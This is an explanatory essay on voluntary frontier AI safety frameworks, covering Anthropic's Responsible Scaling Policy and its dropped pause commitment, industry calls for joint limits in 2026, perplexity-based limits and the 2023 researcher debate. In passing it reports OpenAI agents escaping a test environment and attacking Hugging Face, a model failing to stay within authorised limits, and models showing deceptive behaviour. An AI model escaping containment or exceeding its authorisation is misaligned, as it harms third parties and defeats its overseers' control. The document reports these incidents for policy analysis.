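# How safety advocates, industry, accelerationists and AI ethics critics judge voluntary AI safety frameworks

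## What voluntary safety frameworks are and who judges them

A voluntary safety framework is a document in which an AI developer chooses to state which severe risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Most companies that write them are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a name that people also used for a time for such frameworks in general. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

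People who follow AI closely disagree about the value of voluntary safety frameworks, and this is hard to understand without knowing what a company commits to when it writes one.

### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a stake in these policies because it proposed the idea in 2023. All twelve companies describe safeguards for releasing a model, some arrangement for accountability and a way of revising the policy. Eleven also cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

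A company can have a framework that promises rather little, and fewer companies make the more demanding promises. Nine companies name the level of ability at which new safeguards apply, and nine set conditions for holding back a release. Eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that brings out everything a model can do.

Most of the argument is about the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a given dangerous ability, stated safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, argued for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He thinks its appeal is that people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive. People who expect them next year can expect the safeguards then too, and people who expect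 none can still make the promise because they expect it to require little more than running some tests.

### One commitment, step by step

Biological weapons are the standard example. Few people know how to make one, and fewer still would want to. A model that could guide a novice through making one would give expert help to anyone who asked. Anthropic (2023) addressed this danger in version 1.0 of its RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023.

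The commitment starts from a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it takes effect. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely after the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, and put its model of the day, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" over what search engines and textbooks already offer. Catastrophic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (Level 3 had a second trigger, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help.)

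This is stricter than it sounds. Anthropic counted whatever a model could do after further training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training, because that is almost certainly enough to stop a model refusing dangerous requests. It also left other companies' language models out of the baseline, so that another company's dangerous product would not excuse one of its own.

Anthropic gave no figure for "substantially". The October revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the threshold more plainly, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper puts rough numbers on a similar threshold. A model would meet it by giving a college-educated attacker with perhaps $50,000 and six months a chance of success above,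 say, 10 per cent.

Anthropic committed to testing for level-3 abilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computing power.) It designed the tests so that a model should trigger them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear. If the ability would appear at 60 units, for example, a model should trigger the test at about 10. A model just under 10 units at one test could grow to just under 40 by the next, where it would trigger the test while still well short of 60.

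The arithmetic works if ability rises smoothly with compute and the test measures the right thing. In 2023 the second condition was still unsettled for biology. Anthropic had published five sample tasks and a 50 per cent pass mark for the danger of models copying themselves, but it was still developing its biological weapons test with outside experts. It acknowledged disagreement at every level, including over which abilities mattered.

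In the ideal experiment, determined novices would try to make a weapon with a model's help, and testers would compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. A poor score on such questions is reassuring, but a good score proves much less, since answering questions is easier than coaching someone through months of work. Under Anthropic's 2024 revision, the company would deal with this uncertainty by acting as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

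Once a model trips the test, it needs two sets of safeguards, because an attacker can get help from it in two ways. He can use a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets round the public version's training to refuse, or he can steal the weights and remove that training. Against theft, Anthropic promised that before training a level-3 model it would have security that terrorist groups and criminal hackers would be unlikely to defeat and that a state could defeat only at significant expense. Against misuse by customers, the company could release the model only after leading experts had attacked its defences for at least many dozens of hours per subject and failed to extract seriously dangerous help.

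Anthropic's policy included a pause commitment, a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models when its safeguards are inadequate. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. If the test had tripped far too early, the company could write a new test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to level 3, training would stay stopped until the security measures existed. If the model had already passed level 3, staff would lock down access to the weights and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic allowed for loosening the commitment in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 revision put milder remedies first, such as blocking certain answers, and kept withdrawing the model, deleting the weights and halting training as fallbacks.

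Anthropic's own staff set the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results. Under the 2024 version of its framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer were to make the final decision and then share it with the board.

The commitment has had visible effects. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level-3 safeguards, including more than 100 security controls and a set of classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. A cautious policy should work this way, applying safeguards before the need for them is certain. The release is weaker evidence that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready, because in this case they were ready in time.

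### From promises to laws, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, shortly before the frameworks appeared, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, lists security testing before release, sharing information on managing risks, and investing in cybersecurity. The companies promised to do certain kinds of work but attached no thresholds. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation.

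Anthropic's RSP followed two months later. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three differed in how tightly they bound the company. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards were applied, and keep developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind named its thresholds but at first left itself free to choose the safeguards case by case, as the Carnegie Endowment paper points out.

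On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, among others, as well as the leading American companies. Each company was to say which risks it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, according to the UK government, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

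Legislators then took up the idea. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all built on the companies' documents. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the RSP. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions.

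### What "voluntary" now means

Safety frameworks were voluntary in 2023 because no AI law required companies to write them and no AI regulator was in place to punish a company that ignored its own. California now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the statute text reproduced by METR. The framework must cover certain subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company still largely decides where to set those thresholds and how strong to make its safeguards.

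A company can also keep its legal document separate from its voluntary one, as Anthropic does. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and leaves legal duties that go beyond it to separate documents. To find out whether a particular promise has legal force, a reader must first check which document it is in.

### Who judges them

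Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who worry most about catastrophic risk. Some designed the frameworks, and others think only halting development would be enough. Frontier developers write the frameworks and defend them. Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most attempts to slow it do more harm than they prevent.

AI ethics critics judge AI mainly by its present-day harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, sexual deepfakes, harm to children and loss of work, and by who holds power over it. Government officials have to decide whether to rely on the frameworks, copy them into law or replace them with binding rules, meaning legal duties with an enforcer and a penalty. The public mostly encounters the issue as a general question about whether companies can police themselves, and gives its views in opinion surveys.

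These are camps of opinion, and individuals do not always fit within one. Karnofsky worked with METR on the public case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt them. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced that he had left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, for a think tank. Williams and Freund report that by 2026 he had led the development of the RSP version that dropped the pause commitment. People like him know the documents from working on them and also have reasons to think well of them. Their employer is a poor guide to whether that knowledge or those reasons matter more in a given argument.

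### Four questions behind a verdict

Someone who says the frameworks work, or that they are worthless, may be answering any of four questions: whether companies keep their promises, whether the promises would be enough if kept, what the frameworks displace, and which harms they cover.

Whether a company has kept its promises is partly a matter of record. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six organisations that agreed to the Seoul commitments but had published no framework when METR compiled the list, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Other cases depend on what counts as a breach. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company treated Claude Opus 4 as a level-3 model with no public definition of level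 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Anthropic did make the promise and did revise the levels, so the dispute is over whether a company can release itself from a promise by amending the document that contains it.

A company could also keep every promise without reducing the danger. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky concedes that he does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that as a given ability gets cheaper to build, more developers will have it, including some who promised nothing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if people had written such commitments in 2020, they would have named deceptive behaviour as a trigger. Models have since shown it or come close, so the essay concludes that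 companies should pause now. This argument has some force, though it depends heavily on what one imagines people would have written in 2020.

Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires guessing what would have happened without the framework. A framework might take the place of a stricter law or a pause, keep a useful product off the market, or draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Karnofsky hoped instead that voluntary frameworks would serve as prototypes for regulation, and the laws that Williams and Freund list suggest that to some extent they did. That counts against the claim that frameworks simply hold off legislation, but it doesn't show whether legislators would have written tougher laws without company documents to start from.

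Anthropic confined its 2023 policy to large-scale destruction that a model directly causes, and left bias, misinformation and privacy to other work. Most companies drew a similar boundary. The most common subjects in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but Cohere includes outputs that result in illegal discrimination, and Nvidia lists unlawful discrimination at scale. The boundary has a practical reason, which is that if-then commitments suit disasters that can be prevented in advance better than harms that build up over many small incidents. But a critic who thinks those small incidents are the main damage AI does could agree that Anthropic's promises about biological weapons were good, and that it had kept them all, and still rate the framework lower for leaving those incidents out.

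## How developers justify writing their own safety rules

Frontier developers defend voluntary frameworks by arguing that they know their own systems better than outsiders do and that AI changes faster than legislatures can write laws. They add that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it, and that the practices it develops there can later become law for everyone.

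Anthropic has made this argument most fully, and its version has changed a good deal since 2023. The company first promised to stop development on its own if its safeguards fell short. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone might make the world less safe. By the autumn, its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down together.

### Knowledge and speed

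A company that trains a model can test it long before anyone else can, and can change the tests as it learns more. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests to decide whether a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic explains in the changelog to version 3.0 of its RSP that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. If a company's own board can't keep up with these changes, a legislature is unlikely to write the right tests into a statute.

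This is a good reason for developers to help write the rules, but a weaker one for letting them judge their own compliance, because the company that knows most about a model also stands to lose most if the model turns out to be too dangerous to sell. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

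The argument that companies can update safety rules faster than governments can is easier to accept. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Voluntary frameworks can keep closer to that pace. Anthropic revised its own four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026.

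A company that can correct its own safety rules quickly can also loosen them quickly. In 2024 Anthropic relaxed its testing schedule from every three months to every six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training, but kept the trigger based on growth in computing effort. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule to fix a problem or because the new rule was more convenient.

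### Staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic builds AI despite believing that it could cause a catastrophe. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to start what he calls a "race to the top" by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety.

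Rivals followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, which is some evidence for the idea, but they were slower to copy the more demanding parts. Several companies in METR's comparison, for example, leave out conditions for halting development.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different reason for staying. In a passage that Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, Pachocki writes that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Powerful and well-behaved systems could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But the company has to build these systems first, and they could themselves misbehave. Pachocki also warns against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness.

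Developers also hope that good practice will become law, which would make their case for voluntary rules temporary. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying in January that transparency legislation is the right place to start. Such a law mostly requires every frontier developer to publish what the more careful ones already publish. By February, Anthropic wanted more, including rules harmonised across countries to avoid a race to the bottom, with lighter duties for small developers. A company that defends voluntary rules as a prototype for law should welcome the law when it comes, and outsiders can check whether it does.

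### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this. Anthropic argues that the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that each company would do better if all held back but has little reason to hold back alone. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

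Anthropic therefore split its framework into what it plans to do regardless of other developers and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For models that could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons worse than any seen before, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably misuse or steal them. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. For itself, Anthropic plans to extend its existing level-3 protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them. It says it will try to advance the industry recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

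Two new documents partly replace the old promise. Anthropic sets public goals for its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic must also write a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether their benefits justify that danger. The report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significant further risk.

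In the reports, Anthropic may now argue that a model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose, a kind of reasoning it used to rule out. For example, if two rivals already sell models that would help a novice make a biological weapon, a third such model from Anthropic would be just as dangerous taken alone, but it would add little to what an attacker could already do. To use this argument, Anthropic must admit when the total danger is high, compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must approve the report.

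Outsiders get more access than before, but their review is limited. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete text and may publish criticism. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

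Anthropic kept some promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if every competitor with such a model can make that case and Anthropic cannot yet match their safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic had that situation in mind when it dropped the pause commitment, and it is also the situation in which a pause would hurt the company most.

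The later revisions did not restore the commitment. In version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, Anthropic repeats its collective action argument almost word for word and mainly rewrites the thresholds. Under version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The second test is harder to meet than the old one if that earlier rate was higher than the 2018–2024 rate. The replacement test is new, and a company can check it against its own payroll more easily than it can measure the progress of a whole field.

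### Is it futile to stop alone?

A pause by one company is useless only if at least one rival is close enough behind to take its place, keeps going, and has safeguards that are no better. The pause does harm only if what the company gives up, such as research on the newest models and influence over policy, also outweighs the danger it removes by stopping.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a pause by either company depends mostly on how the other responds. Two companies could reach an agreement more easily than a dozen equals, which weakens the claim that nothing can be done without the whole industry.

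The claim also fits some dangers much better than others. If one company's model refuses to help a would-be poisoner, another company's model may help, so one company's caution can achieve little. The claim fits accidents inside a company's own training runs less well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not been running those agents, whatever its rivals were doing.

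OpenAI did pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

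OpenAI also gave up releasing the successor to GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, after the successor did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Reuters identified the successor as GPT-6.1 Astra and reported that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the idea that a frontier company will fall too far behind if it stops while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped without a joint agreement and remained competitive. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes figures OpenAI had published by late November, which included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. However, stopping for weeks to fix a known fault sets a company back much less than stopping until an open research problem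 is solved, and Anthropic's 2023 promise could have required the longer kind of stop. Some of the field also carried on. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, 9to5Google reported, although it must have trained most of the model before OpenAI's September pause.

### The turn to joint limits and law

If stopping alone achieves too little, the obvious remedy is for companies to stop or slow down together. Within a week in September 2026, both leading companies said something close to this. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki argued that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. According to AInauten's summary, also titled *An Alien Mind*, he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry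 agreed on shared standards. He also wanted commitments like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become requirements enforced by auditors or public bodies. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had changed his mind. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond what people can follow, and agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone well beyond their assigned task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of that kind could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought that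 even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment.

Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who would work permanently inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company trains and safeguards its models as it claims, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this part alone. Next, he wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He writes that companies should begin while legislatures work, since laws take time. But some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

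Outside evaluators are most relevant to the argument about rivals. A company that slows down under an agreement needs to know that the others are slowing down too. It cannot learn this from a published framework, but evaluators with access to training records could find out. Their access would also weaken the claim that only developers know enough to judge their systems, by giving outsiders much of the same knowledge.

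The plan moves the hardest part of the problem from companies to countries. Amodei does not want a slowdown that lets China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also backs limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. Alberto also reports that President Trump refused to slow down. Anyone who argued in February that Anthropic could not stop while OpenAI continued can make the same argument about the United States and China.

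Other company leaders responded quickly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

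| Company | Stated reason or position in 2026 | Where restraint would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace | Outside evaluators, common limits and law |
| OpenAI | Powerful AI is needed for defence, but monitoring may not keep up with it | Common limits and mandatory national rules |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis supports Amodei's proposal | The evaluators and agreements that Amodei proposed |
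| Meta | The industry as a whole need not slow down | A company's own decisions, such as the delay of Muse |
| xAI | Amodei is right, but research is unlikely to slow | Companies withholding new abilities from the public |

Agreeing with an essay is easy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible public share offering. A company in that position has reason both to look responsible and to keep its products ahead. Altman's promise on evaluators is the most useful of the replies because outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

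By November, Amodei was writing about legislation as well as agreements between companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI laws and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily towards them. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers build it and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. The phrase "or required" shows how far he had moved from a framework that relied on the company's own willingness.

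### Pachocki's common limits

Companies that agree to stop at the same point need a way to tell when they have reached it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki suggests basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone.

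A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. To find its perplexity, a tester takes a text the model has not seen and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. The fourth root of that is about 0.32, which is the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is one divided by this typical probability, or about 3.16. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1.

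OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which in this example is about 1.15. On its main test set, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that a later model, at about 0.76, began answering long-open mathematical questions. Small gains in prediction accompanied very large gains in ability. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then to 47 per cent.

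Pachocki thinks this is why the measure is useful. Tests of specific tasks quickly go out of date, and developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. He expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Unlike an if-then commitment, a limit on perplexity would apply even if nobody had thought to test for the right ability.

Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the other obvious quantity to limit. Developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, so a limit on it would become looser every year, while improvements from better training methods would show up in a model's perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and urges other companies to publish their models' figures.

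A limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get round because perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Methods that developers apply afterwards, such as training a model to reason step by step, can greatly raise its abilities without improving the score. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, despite being released nearly three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed almost everything OpenAI released up to late 2025. Pachocki lists this weakness himself and proposes "other measurements" alongside perplexity, which the limit would have to rely on heavily.

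Companies would also struggle to compare their scores. OpenAI took its figures from a fixed sample of its own internal code, and other companies use other data. Their models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its log-perplexity on that word is about 0.69. If another treats the word as one token with a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity is about 1.39, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. Testers can correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on a text that no company had trained on. Microsoft's AI chief raised the problem of comparison, and Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

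Nobody knows how far the score can fall, though it can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable. In his list of weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces, Pachocki expects that as the score nears its minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Companies would then have to set a limit very precisely when they understood least about what lay beyond it.

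The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He estimates that new abilities may appear in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as a ceiling. His only example of the milestone is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, and companies would still have to agree on how well that successor must work. He sees some urgency because he thinks AI could help produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Altman backed the proposal and linked it to the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House Accord. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), published the day after the essay, found no signed agreement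 and no public response from another laboratory.

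## Why safety researchers split over the frameworks in 2023

Safety researchers were arguing among themselves about pauses, common limits and outside checks three years before company leaders took up these ideas. In autumn 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Britain was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety, and a British minister had discussed responsible scaling in a speech. Researchers who thought AI could cause a catastrophe were divided over whether to welcome these developments.

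One camp saw the policies as a first step, in which companies would accept conditions for stopping that governments would later turn into law. Evan Hubinger made this case in the most detail in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), and Karnofsky and the safety researcher Paul Christiano also supported this view.

The other camp saw the policies as a distraction that would reassure governments while companies kept building. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Simeon Campos (2023) compared the policies with safety practice in other dangerous industries. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) accused people who supported the policies of hiding what they believed. Most of these posts appeared within two weeks in October, on forums where the writers could answer one another.

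### What both camps believed

Karnofsky thought that if developers stayed on their current path and soon built sufficiently advanced AI, there was a 10 to 90 per cent chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world, or that something similar would happen. He wrote that the world would have paused if everyone had shared his views. The pause would have covered larger models, better algorithms and the most useful chips, and might have lasted decades.

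Hubinger told Leahy and Alfour that he would press a button to impose a 50-year halt on all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Leahy and Alfour thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone would die unless that progress stopped. The two camps' views on the size of the danger were too similar to explain their quarrel.

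They also agreed that voluntary promises were not enough. METR, then known as ARC Evals, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that such promises would not adequately contain the risks. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some developers would not adopt them, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Karnofsky thought the right law would almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

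The main dispute was therefore over what weak early policies would do to the chances of strong law later.

Some of the people who expected the frameworks to help had a stake in them. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind RSPs. These ties are a good reason to check the premises of their arguments closely, though someone trying to protect Anthropic's sales would be unlikely to say he wanted the whole industry to stop.

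### Whether a conditional pause could win support

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company paused. Hubinger welcomed the public pressure but thought the demand was too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. In his view, someone with no such condition in mind wants a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for the time being.

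Hubinger expected companies to accept conditions more easily than an immediate halt, which would make them give up products they could sell this year. The strictest conditions would apply only to future models, so companies would be giving up profits they might never see. He also thought that early successes would bring more influence. He compared this to American presidents, who tend to find it easier to get bills through Congress after they have already passed some.

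Karnofsky thought stopping under certain conditions could win support from people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected companies to solve the problems in time, and people who cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Once they had agreed to any conditions, he thought, it would be possible to argue for stricter ones.

He also feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a bad partial one. If a government banned large training runs but chips and algorithms kept improving, progress might be much faster once the ban ended. He would probably have welcomed an American law that capped training runs at the existing level until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risk, even if enforcement was weak at first. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

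Opponents replied that what is politically possible depends partly on what respected people say is possible. One commenter under Hubinger's post argued that each time Anthropic or METR called a moratorium unrealistic, they made it less realistic. METR's original post, part of which appears in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, gave some grounds for this complaint by describing RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it was too early to worry. On 26 October, after complaints from readers, METR revised the post to refer to "broad appeal" and to state that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

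Karnofsky and Campos had a similar argument about the word "compromise". Karnofsky had called RSPs a robustly good compromise with people whose views differed from his. Campos objected that the strong criticism from people who wanted more caution showed otherwise, and that Karnofsky was compromising only with people more optimistic than himself. Karnofsky agreed that he had meant those people, and said that a deal with them was the most likely way to make progress. Choosing allies this way is sensible if the optimists can block a law, but it gives people who wanted more caution no reason to consider themselves party to the deal.

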